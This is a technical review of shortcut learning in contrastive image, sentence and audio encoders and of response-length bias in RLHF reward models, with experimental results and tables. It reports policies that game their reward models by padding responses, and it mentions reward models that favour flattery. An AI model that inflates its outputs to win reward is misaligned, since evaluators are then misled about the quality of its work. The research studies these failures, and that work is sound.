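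Negatives quickly become less useful as they get easier. With all the negatives, a linear classifier recognised 67.5% of objects. Training on only the hardest 5% gave 66.7%, the next 5% gave 51.9%, and the 5% after that gave 19.5%, although this last figure varied a lot between runs. Each slice contained the same number of negatives, so quantity can't explain the differences between slices.

Without the hardest 5% of negatives, the encoder still reached about 62% accuracy, so a large number of easier negatives can teach an encoder a good deal about objects. Cai and colleagues call the hardest 5% necessary, which is true only for reaching full accuracy.

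Hard negatives tended to show objects related to the anchor's, such as another breed of dog. This suggests that they help because the encoder needs finer details to separate them from the anchor, but the researchers did not test whether this relatedness caused the benefit. Some of the very easiest negatives were also closely related to the anchor, because the encoder had placed some similar breeds almost at opposite ends of its space. A negative that is easy for a model can therefore look much like the anchor to a person.

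Further tests confirmed that the hardest 0.1% of negatives do harm because they include images from the anchor's own class. At a temperature of 0.07, removing all same-class negatives raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.6%, while removing only the other-class negatives among the hardest 0.1% lowered it to 63.7%. If an anchor and a negative both show a beagle, the encoder can separate them only by details such as pose, lighting or background, so the loss rewards it for encoding those details.

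*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) derives a similar problem for models that match medical scans to written reports. Several reports can describe the same scan with equal accuracy, but the loss treats only one of them as the positive. Once the model has learned the clinical content, it can lower the loss further only by using details that identify the exact report, such as its wording, or border markers and medical devices visible in the scan. Negatives that are too hard can therefore encourage shortcuts, as easy ones do.

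### Two ways to weaken a shortcut

Since harder comparisons only exchanged one feature for another, Robinson and colleagues looked for a method that would keep both. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, changes the encoder's vectors instead of the images:

1. Encode the anchor, the positive and the negatives as usual.
2. Move the positive's vector a distance $\varepsilon$ directly away from the anchor's vector, and move each negative's vector the same distance in the anchor's direction. These are the small shifts that increase the loss most.
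3. Recalculate the loss. Because the anchor's vector has length 1, the shifts lower the positive's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raise each negative's similarity by $\varepsilon$.
4. Train on the average of the original loss and the recalculated one.

With a single negative, the recalculated loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{s^+ - s^- - 2\varepsilon}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose an encoder already separates a pair by colour, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1. The margin is 8 and the gradient weight is about 0.0003. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 reduces the margin to 6 and raises the weight to about 0.0025, roughly seven times as much. This strengthens the training signal for learning another difference between the images, while the original loss still favours using colour.

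The researchers looked for the real photographs closest to the shifted vectors to see how the shifts changed an image's content. A small shift away from a photograph of a car led to a different car with a similar pose and colour, while a large shift changed the pose, colour and type of vehicle.

On Trifeature, the method made colour, shape and texture easier to read out at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition slightly without making digits harder to read. Gains on ordinary images were modest, with accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, rising from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the vectors explained 62% of the variation in a breathing measure, up from 57%. Developers can use the method without knowing what the shortcut is, but for the same reason they don't learn from it which feature it has weakened. Robinson and colleagues also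 say it is not suited to removing shortcuts at the level of individual pixels.

When developers do know the shortcut, they can build negatives that share it. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) cut random patches from the anchor image, tiled them into a mosaic, and added it as an extra negative. The mosaic has nearly the same colours and textures as the anchor, but no recognisable object. To separate the two, the encoder has to use something that the positive has and the mosaic lacks, such as overall shape. An encoder trained in the usual way gave the mosaics an average similarity to the anchor of 0.30, compared with almost zero for random images.

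In the clearest test, Ge and colleagues removed colour jittering, the random colour changes that contrastive methods normally apply to each view so that an encoder can't match views by colour. Without it, MoCo v2 scored 70.44% on ImageNet-100, and adding the mosaics raised this to 76.42%. With jittering and no mosaics, it scored about 77.9%, so negatives with the anchor's colours recovered most of the lost accuracy.

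Putting more weight on the mosaics brought back the trade-off. With jittering in place, a moderate weight raised accuracy on photographs to 79.4% and accuracy on sketches from 28.2% to 31.8%. A higher weight raised accuracy on sketches to 34.0%, but accuracy on photographs fell to 75.6%, below where it had started. Much of the loss was in fine distinctions. Accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising that the picture showed a dog barely changed. Coat texture is useful for identifying breeds, so a shortcut in one task can be good evidence in another.

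Ge and colleagues also compared the two remedies. On photographs they performed almost equally, with 81.5% for the mosaics and 81.2% for the best version of implicit feature modification, against 80.0% for MoCo v2 alone. On sketches, where texture and colour are less useful, the mosaics scored 34.2% and implicit feature modification 31.9%. Building negatives around a known shortcut seems to help most when the new images lack that shortcut.

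### Newer encoders

Many newer image encoders train on captions. CLIP, the best-known example, learns to match each photograph to its own caption among many others. CLIP has a weakness like the one in the two-digit experiment. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP often fails to pick out a person when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the picture.

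The image vector still contains some information about the less prominent objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with known objects. When a scene had two objects, a linear classifier could read an object's attributes from the image vector with about 0.9 accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 0.6 in crowded scenes, still well above chance.

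Newer encoders also pick up traces of how an image was processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders on images they had compressed, sharpened or resized by known amounts, often too small for people to notice. A linear classifier given the vectors from some caption-trained encoders could identify each of these changes more than 80% of the time.

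These traces can override content. The researchers took 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene shot with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. They gave an encoder one photograph as the query and had it find the other among many candidates. All the encoders did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect fell below 85%.

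Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. Encoders trained on images alone were less so, possibly because their training changes the images much more heavily. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a caption model with and without such changes. The changes reduced the traces in its vectors. They still can't say for certain what caused the problem in the finished encoders, because those also differ in data and design.

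The most direct recent test of the role of negatives is Tonmoy's (2026) *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, which studied a model that matches audio clips to captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice from 35% to 21%.

Tonmoy then trained the model further on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotional speech or sounds such as laughter. This had almost no effect on emotion recognition. A typical caption also described the scene, for example a man yelling with ducks nearby, so the model could match the clip to the caption by detecting the duck sounds.

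Replacing these captions with 16 short descriptions of the tone of voice, while keeping the audio the same, raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%, so there was again a trade-off between learning one feature and learning the other.

Making the negatives more similar was not enough to improve emotion accuracy. When Tonmoy grouped clips from similar scenes into the same batches, accuracy was 22.2%, slightly below the 23.1% for random batches. The captions still differed in enough small details for the model to tell them apart without using the voice. A model learns a new feature from hard negatives only if they remove the differences it can already use.

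The result is limited because the experiment covers a single model and, as Tonmoy acknowledges, the new captions amount to emotion labels. The gain was also much smaller on improvised speech, from 20.4% to 22.3%. But the original captions mentioned emotion too, and the model used that information only when the captions contained little else.

### From images to preference pairs

The temperature and hard-negative experiments kept the images fixed and changed only the difficulty of the comparisons, so they show that difficulty affects which features an encoder learns. None of them used preference labels, so they can't show whether preference data works the same way. A linear classifier can reveal that an encoder has ignored shape, but not whether an annotator chose a longer answer for its length or for what the extra sentences explained.

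## Sentence length as a shortcut in text embeddings

Length can also be a shortcut in contrastive learning. The best-studied case is SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), a method for training sentence encoders. Its training pairs make length a useful cue, but it is harder to show how much the encoder relies on it.

### How SimCSE builds its pairs

Image encoders can learn from two crops of one photograph, but cropping a sentence may change its meaning. SimCSE therefore encodes the unaltered sentence twice. During training, dropout sets a random tenth of certain values inside the network to zero, so the two passes give slightly different vectors, one used as the anchor and the other as the positive. The other sentences in the batch, usually 63, are the negatives, and the loss is InfoNCE.

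The positive therefore always has the same length as the anchor, while most negatives do not. *ESimCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) argued that this teaches the encoder to treat sentences of similar length as similar in meaning.

As a rough estimate, suppose sentence lengths are spread evenly over 30 values. The positive matches the anchor's length every time, and a random negative matches it one time in 30. The best contrastive score depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 30. Length alone would rule out about 61 of the 63 negatives, but the encoder would need something else to reject the other two. Length is therefore a weaker shortcut than the corner patches or random integers in the image experiments.

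Shared words are a much stronger cue than length. Miao, Du and Zhang (2023) measured the share of words that two sentences have in common in *DebCSE*. In SimCSE's training pairs, it was 1.0 for positives and 0.09 for negatives. In pairs where people wrote one sentence to agree with or contradict the other, it was 0.38 for agreement and 0.28 for contradiction. An encoder that has learned to match words gets little further benefit from matching lengths, so we can't tell from the training pairs alone whether SimCSE uses length.

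### Measuring the bias

Wu and colleagues tested the published SimCSE model on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They split the pairs by whether the lengths differed by more than three words. The average difference between the model's similarity score and the human rating was 18.18 points for pairs of similar length and 16.34 for the others. The researchers took this 1.84-point gap as confirmation of the length bias.

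To fix this, they repeated some of the words in the positive, so that "I like this apple" might become "I like like this apple apple". This changes the length and mostly preserves the meaning. The repetition raised the score on the development set of STS-B, one of the seven datasets, from 82.45 to 84.09. Scores are rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

Two of their other results make it less clear that length explains the gain. Adding more negatives from earlier batches, without repeating words, raised the score almost as much, to 83.98. Inserting common words such as "the" also changes the length, but it gave only 81.72 even with the extra negatives. These insertions may have distorted the sentences enough to cancel any benefit.

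Repetition also removes only part of the length cue. At the setting that worked best, a 20-token sentence gains between zero and six tokens. If each number is equally likely, the positive matches the anchor's length one time in seven, and the ratio of 30 falls to about 4. The positive is also never shorter than the anchor, which is a new regularity. *PCL* (2022) argues that any single way of building positives can create shortcuts, so it mixes several.

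The full method, ESimCSE, combines repetition with the extra negatives. It raised the average score on the seven test sets from 76.25 to 78.27, and the difference between the two length groups fell from 1.84 points to 0.71. The results for each dataset are less tidy. This table gives the error on pairs of similar length minus the error on the other pairs:

| Dataset | SimCSE | ESimCSE |
|---|---|---|
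| STS12 | 0.36 | −0.96 |
| STS13 | 7.07 | 4.83 |
| STS14 | 7.63 | 6.99 |
| STS15 | 0.24 | −1.81 |
| STS16 | −4.83 | −5.39 |
| STS-B | 0.79 | −0.59 |
| SICK-R | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| Average | 1.84 | 0.71 |

Most of SimCSE's average comes from two datasets, and on STS16 the difference has the opposite sign. The average absolute difference barely changes, from 3.23 to 3.21, so the overall average fell largely because negative values now cancel more of the positive ones. Still, the difference fell on six of the seven datasets, as we would expect if the encoder now favoured equal lengths less. The right value may not be zero, because pairs of similar length may differ from other pairs in topic or wording.

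The errors themselves rose, from 18.18 to 22.38 for pairs of similar length and from 16.34 to 21.67 for the rest. Test scores can still improve when this happens, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the similarities. Adding 5 points to every pair's similarity, for example, changes the errors but not the ranking. ESimCSE does seem to give higher similarities in general. In a separate test on sentences that shared only a few words, its average similarity was 36.8, compared with 26.4 for SimCSE.

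This change of scale makes the drop from 1.84 to 0.71 harder to interpret. If ESimCSE narrows the range of similarities, the difference between the groups could shrink even if length matters as much as before. A better test would take pairs with the same human rating and check whether pairs of similar length still rank higher in similarity.

### Pairs on which length misleads

Tan, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *A Sentence is Worth 128 Pseudo Tokens*, tested SimCSE on sentence pairs whose difference in length was a misleading sign of how similar they were in meaning. From five of the datasets, they selected pairs that were similar in meaning but differed in length by more than five words, and pairs that were different in meaning but differed in length by fewer than two. On STS15, SimCSE's score fell from 80.91 on the full dataset to 70.27 on the selected pairs.

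An encoder that relies on length should do badly on these pairs, but they may be harder for any encoder. For example, "The talks failed" and "The negotiations came to an end without the two sides reaching an agreement" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "the". An encoder that ignored length and relied on shared words would also get this pair wrong.

Tan and colleagues' own method, PT-BERT, provides a partial check on whether length caused the drop. During training, it uses attention to map every sentence onto the same sequence of 128 artificial tokens, so positives and negatives all have the same length. If length caused the whole drop, PT-BERT should do about as well on the selected pairs as on the full datasets.

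| Dataset | SimCSE, all pairs | SimCSE, selected pairs | PT-BERT, all pairs | PT-BERT, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 68.40 | 66.54 | 71.20 | 72.02 |
| STS13 | 82.41 | 78.50 | 83.76 | 80.24 |
| STS14 | 74.38 | 68.76 | 76.34 | 72.92 |
| STS15 | 80.91 | 70.27 | 82.63 | 74.50 |
| STS16 | 78.56 | 71.31 | 78.90 | 72.50 |

SimCSE lost 5.9 points on average, and PT-BERT, which was designed to ignore length, lost 4.1, about 70% as much. Either the selected pairs are harder for other reasons or PT-BERT still uses length to some extent. But PT-BERT's lead over SimCSE grows from 1.6 points on all pairs to 3.4 on the selected ones, which is consistent with a modest length bias in SimCSE.

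However, it's not clear that PT-BERT's gains come from removing differences in length. It averaged 77.74 on the seven test sets with 128 artificial tokens, but only 75.88 with 64 and 75.55 with 256, both below SimCSE's 76.25. All three versions give every sentence the same length, so equal length alone can't explain the improvement.

Tan and colleagues also varied the maximum input length in SimCSE's training. SimCSE normally cuts sentences off at 32 tokens, which removes some of the differences in length. When they raised the limit to 64, the average score fell from 76.25 to 75.20, and at 128 it was 75.29. They suggest that the longer inputs made length a more reliable cue, so the encoder used it more.

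A one-point drop is too small to support this. In *Unsupervised hard Negative Augmentation for contrastive learning*, Shu and Lampos (2024) retrained SimCSE with ten random seeds and got scores from 73.95 to 76.51, with a mean of 75.16 and a standard deviation of 0.79. The score with longer inputs is almost exactly this mean, while the published 76.25 came from a fairly lucky run. *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022) reports similar variation over five seeds, with a mean of 75.74 and a standard deviation of 0.90.

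The same variation makes it hard to judge whether word repetition helps. When Tan and colleagues duplicated words in an encoder that also drew extra negatives from a queue, the average score fell from 75.46 to 75.08. This doesn't reproduce the benefit that Wu and colleagues found, but the drop is too small to show that repetition does harm.

### Retrieval and absolute length

Search is a harder test because a short query has to match a much longer document. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders on 14 retrieval datasets. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when relevant documents ranked near the top. ESimCSE scored lower than SimCSE with the smaller BERT model (0.183 against 0.220) but higher with the larger one (0.214 against 0.195). If ESimCSE's repetition of a few words had fixed a serious length bias, we might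 expect it to help with both models.

Xiao and colleagues changed the positives more, by repeating the whole sentence a random number of times, up to a limit of 256 tokens. They otherwise kept SimCSE's procedure. With a small encoder trained on Wikipedia, the average score rose from 0.126 to 0.182, and all 14 datasets improved. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average still reached 0.178, so most of the gain didn't depend on very long inputs. This is better evidence that same-length positives do harm, because little else changed. The benefit was much smaller when they trained on passages from a search dataset. The average rose from 0.118 to 0.127, and three datasets got worse.

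In other experiments, they found a different length effect. After contrastive training on short questions, an encoder gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a similarity of 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times raised the similarity to 0.42. Both texts grew by the same factor, so a bias toward matching lengths doesn't easily explain the increase. The encoder seems to produce more similar embeddings for long texts, at least when it has trained only on short ones.

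This effect persists in some widely used encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to the same number of words. As that number rose from 10 to 150, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in the encoder BGE but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 in the encoder mpnet. Both were trained for sentence similarity, so encoders with such training can still show the effect, but not all do.

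Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues argue that attention concentrates more on a few dominant words in longer texts. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that changes of topic within a text matter more than its length, because the encoder has to average different meanings into one vector. Repeating a question adds no new topic, so their account doesn't explain the jump from 0.06 to 0.42, though it may explain more of what happens in real documents.

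Greater length can also lower a text's score. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that search encoders scored a single sentence of evidence higher than a longer document containing that sentence, probably because the extra text diluted the evidence.

### Matching lengths and greater length

In SimCSE's training pairs, equal length marks a match. In preference data, greater length often marks the winner. We can write both cues as contributions to the margin. Let $\ell$ be the length of a text, and suppose an encoder subtracts $c$ from the similarity for each word of difference in length. Length then contributes

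$$c\,\big(|\ell(x)-\ell(x^-)| - |\ell(x)-\ell(x^+)|\big)$$

to the positive's lead over a negative. The counterpart in the earlier linear reward model is $b\,\Delta\ell$, where $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer the chosen response is.

The encoder uses length relative to the anchor, so for a 12-word anchor, negatives of 4 and 20 words are equally bad matches. The reward model scores longer responses higher whatever the prompt, so a 20-word response always beats a 4-word one. A policy can therefore raise its reward on every prompt by writing more, while no single sentence length matches every anchor.

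The encoder formula also shows why easy negatives are only part of the problem. SimCSE's positive has exactly the anchor's length, so its second term is zero and length never counts against it. If repetition lengthens the positive from 12 words to 15, a 13-word negative is closer in length to the 12-word anchor, and the loss pushes $c$ down. Developers could also choose negatives of the same length as the anchor. Wu and colleagues tried something similar by grouping training sentences by length, with little or no benefit, but the cutoffs between their groups were all between 3 and 8 words. Most Wikipedia sentences are longer than that, so the negatives still varied widely in length.

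DebCSE looks for both positives that share the anchor's meaning but fewer of its words, and negatives that share more of its words but not its meaning. Miao and colleagues found that the full method averaged 80.33 on the seven test sets, compared with 78.82 without the new positives and 78.96 without the new negatives, so the two changes seem to matter about equally.

Making only the negatives harder can add a shortcut. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) shows that when a language model writes the negatives for a search encoder, the encoder can learn to recognise them by signs that a model wrote them. In preference data, the length cue likewise depends on both the chosen and the rejected response.

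## Response length in reward models and the policies trained on them

Singhal and colleagues made length the standard example of a shortcut in preference data. They followed it from the preference pairs into the reward models, and from there into the policies. They used three public datasets whose labels come from different sources:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions. Human annotators chose between the two answers.
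- Stack has pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, of which the researchers used 100,000. The answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short conversational replies written by a language model. One prompt asked for a helpful reply, and another added an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The prompt determines the label, so nobody compared the replies.

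RLCD's pairs have a wide quality gap by design, so they are the most similar of the three to the pairs in the hypothesis. In the other two datasets, both responses are usually real attempts to answer the question.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All three policies learned to write longer responses, with average length rising from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

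### A slight imbalance and a strong correlation

The preference pairs favour longer responses only slightly. Singhal and colleagues measured this with length heuristic accuracy, the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen. To see how much the reward models depended on length, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set.

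| Dataset | Length heuristic accuracy | Reward model accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

It may seem odd that an imbalance of 56 to 44 can produce a correlation of 0.72. The linear reward from earlier, $r = a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$, helps to explain it. If quality and length vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between score and length is

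$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

A model that has learned nothing about quality has $a = 0$ and a correlation of 1, even if $b$ is tiny. At a correlation of 0.72, $a$ and $b$ are about equal. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model has learned little besides length. This seems likely for WebGPT, where the reward model was only 6 percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

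WebGPT has a higher correlation than RLCD, even though RLCD has the largest imbalance in its pairs. This is only weak evidence against wide quality gaps being the main cause of the dependence on length, because the datasets also differ in size, subject and the source of their labels.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

A policy can raise its reward by writing better responses of the same length or by writing longer ones. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length buckets. They calculated how much the average reward rose within each bucket, then averaged these gains, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. They divided the result by the total gain in reward to get the share that did not come from a shift to longer responses.

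Here is an invented example with two buckets:

| Length | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 80 responses, average reward 0.0 | 20 responses, average reward 0.1 |
| 200–219 tokens | 20 responses, average reward 1.0 | 80 responses, average reward 1.1 |

The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement is therefore independent of length, and the rest comes from writing more responses in the longer bucket.

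In the real experiments, the share independent of length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training.

The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because responses from before and after training differed so much in length that few buckets contained many of both. The researchers therefore also trained policies with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. For these policies, the shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

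This method also attributes to length the effect of anything correlated with it. If longer responses contain more facts and the reward model gives higher scores to responses with more facts, the method still counts the gain as a gain from length. The 98% figure for WebGPT is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of length itself.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored everything except length:

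$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when a response has exactly $L$ tokens. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, responses of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5. The targets for Stack and RLCD were 250 and 120.

They compared each policy with its starting model on 500 prompts. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models picked the better response. The table gives each policy's win rate, with its average length in tokens in brackets. For the last row, they took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, without any reinforcement learning.

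| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 2 points, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little.

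A preference for longer responses among the simulated annotators could explain the results on Stack, but not on the other two datasets. There, the longest of eight responses did no better than a typical one, even though it was longer than what the length-only policy wrote. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-only policy did better because of the KL penalty. Repetitive or rambling text would drift too far from the starting model, so the policy had to add length in more sensible ways, such as by being more descriptive.

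If so, the length-only policies improved even though their reward contained no information about quality. A good win rate after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

### Interventions in policy training

The researchers also tried four ways to keep a policy's responses from getting longer without changing the reward model: strengthening the KL penalty, leaving out responses above a length limit, adding a penalty for length, and rescaling the rewards using their recent average and spread.

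In every successful run, the responses were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. The reward never rose in the runs that failed, which were those with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack and those with the length limit on Stack and RLCD.

Rescaling the rewards affected quality differently on each dataset. On WebGPT, it cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators still preferred the shorter responses 49% of the time, so the extra 100 tokens had added almost nothing that these annotators valued. On RLCD, it cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, but the win rate against standard PPO was only 41%.

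DPO policies also wrote longer responses than their starting models, averaging 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than with PPO, but DPO's implicit reward was also less accurate at ranking the held-out pairs.

### Changing the preference pairs

Since changes to policy training did not remove the preference for length, Singhal and colleagues turned to the data. They tried three changes:

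1. Length balancing removes pairs until the chosen response is shorter as often as it is longer, by similar amounts. If the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they drop 100 of the 300.
2. Random re-pairing adds 25% more pairs. Each new pair takes a prompt with its own rejected response and relabels that response as chosen. The new rejected response is one that was chosen for a different prompt.
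3. Confidence-based truncation trains a first reward model, drops the pairs on which it was most confident, and trains a new model on the remaining half or so.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
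| With random re-pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Without confident pairs | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing follows from the linear model, and it removed the correlation on two of the datasets. On WebGPT, accuracy also fell almost to chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little except length. On Stack, accuracy stayed well above chance, which shows that a reward model can learn something other than length from those pairs. Part of the drop in accuracy is probably harmless, because a model that ignores length will score lower on the held-out pairs if longer responses still win more often there.

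On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, which stayed at 0.62. This should not happen in the linear model. The reward model may have learned a feature that correlates with length in new responses. For example, if it learned to give evasive replies lower scores, and evasive replies tend to be short, its scores would rise with length even if it never used length directly. Singhal and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they concluded that the bias is harder to remove on RLCD.

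Random re-pairing is the most informative of the three for the hypothesis. A response to a different prompt is about as easy as a negative can be, and the reward model ranked these added pairs with high confidence. Yet the correlation with length fell on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. In the new pairs, length does not help identify the response that fits the prompt. It may even mislead, because the off-topic response was preferred in its original comparison and so is more likely to be long. This supports the earlier calculation that a reward model's preference for length depends on whether length predicts the label, regardless of the size of the quality gap.

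Dropping the confident pairs tests a different sense of "easy". It reduced the correlation substantially only on Stack, where accuracy also fell by more than 10 points. On WebGPT the correlation hardly changed, so the model still learned to favour longer responses from the remaining pairs.

A lower correlation did not always produce shorter responses. Random re-pairing lowered it on RLCD, but the policy averaged 112 tokens, up from 94 with the original reward model. Balancing on Stack worked best. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than its starting model, and won 57% of comparisons against the standard PPO policy, which averaged 257.

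### Confident predictions

To find out why the bias survived, Singhal and colleagues grouped the training pairs by the reward model's average confidence. When the model strongly favoured one response, it was usually the longer one, whether that was the chosen or the rejected response. On most pairs its confidence was close to zero. The finding concerns the model's confidence rather than the quality gap between the responses, and a model can also be confident about a pair because it has memorised it.

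### A separate network for the shortcut

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, changed the reward model instead of the preference pairs. They trained a large network and a small one together, so that their combined score predicted the preference labels. They added noise to the small network's input, which obscured the meaning but preserved the length. The small network was meant to account for length so that the large one could learn what people want. After training, they discarded the small network and used the large one as the reward model.

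On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the method reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.39 to 0.30 in the reward model with the strongest dependence on length, and from 0.18 to 0.15 in the one with the weakest. One policy's responses grew by 34% when it was trained with an ordinary reward model and by 14% when it was trained with the new one. The new policy's responses won 57% of human comparisons, counting ties as half a win, although Shen and colleagues say that they evaluated only a limited number of samples.

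Training a policy on the small network's scores alone lengthened its responses by 33%, almost as much as training it with the ordinary reward model. This suggests that the small network learned the preference for length. But nothing in the method restricts it to length, so it may have learned other simple features too.

### Longer answers can be better

A reward model's preference for longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect how informative a response is. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar concession about their own method, which tries to remove the correlation between length and reward. They note that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for more detail.

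Some evidence supports this view. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of chatbot verbosity, describes earlier research that split a response's win rate into how desirable the response was regardless of length and how much information it contained. That research found that longer responses won mainly because they contained more information.

Length can also correlate with other good qualities. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged each person to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward model that favoured shorter responses might therefore also favour flattery.

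In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, a policy answers a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate. Before training, it picked paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added more than 100 words of explanation, some of it wrong. A judge would be right to prefer the second answer because its choice is correct, but most of the added text is not a reason to prefer it.

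The correlations alone therefore can't show that a reward model is wrong. The policy results are better evidence, because the simulated annotators judged some much shorter responses to be as good as the longer ones, or better. These results don't show that shorter is always better, since shortening RLCD's responses usually lowered the win rate.

Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter responses also depends on the quality being judged. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the policy trained on it did not write longer responses. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so length may still be a shortcut here, but one that favours shorter responses.

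A stricter test would keep the correctness of a response fixed and change only its length.

### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a test of this kind on five published reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were recent and scored near the top of a public leaderboard. For school maths problems, the researchers collected a wrong solution and a correct one, each about 180 words long. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words.

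The first two columns of results show how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one. The last two show the correlation between score and length among 64 responses to the same prompt, for general requests and for maths problems.

| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and padded | Correlation, general | Correlation, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.168 | 0.297 |
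| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The older model used length as a proxy for quality. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it preferred the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer.

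The newer models have the opposite problem. Padding a correct solution made them more likely to prefer a wrong but shorter one. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and argue that this can overcorrect. The padding may also have introduced some mistakes, which would justify part of the drop.

The correlations in the newer models are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, but much of the difference must come from the prompts and responses the two studies used, because even the older model, which clearly favours length, reached only 0.168 on general requests. Within Fein and colleagues' results, the newer models depend less on length than the older one, although Skywork-Llama-8B comes close to the older model on general requests.

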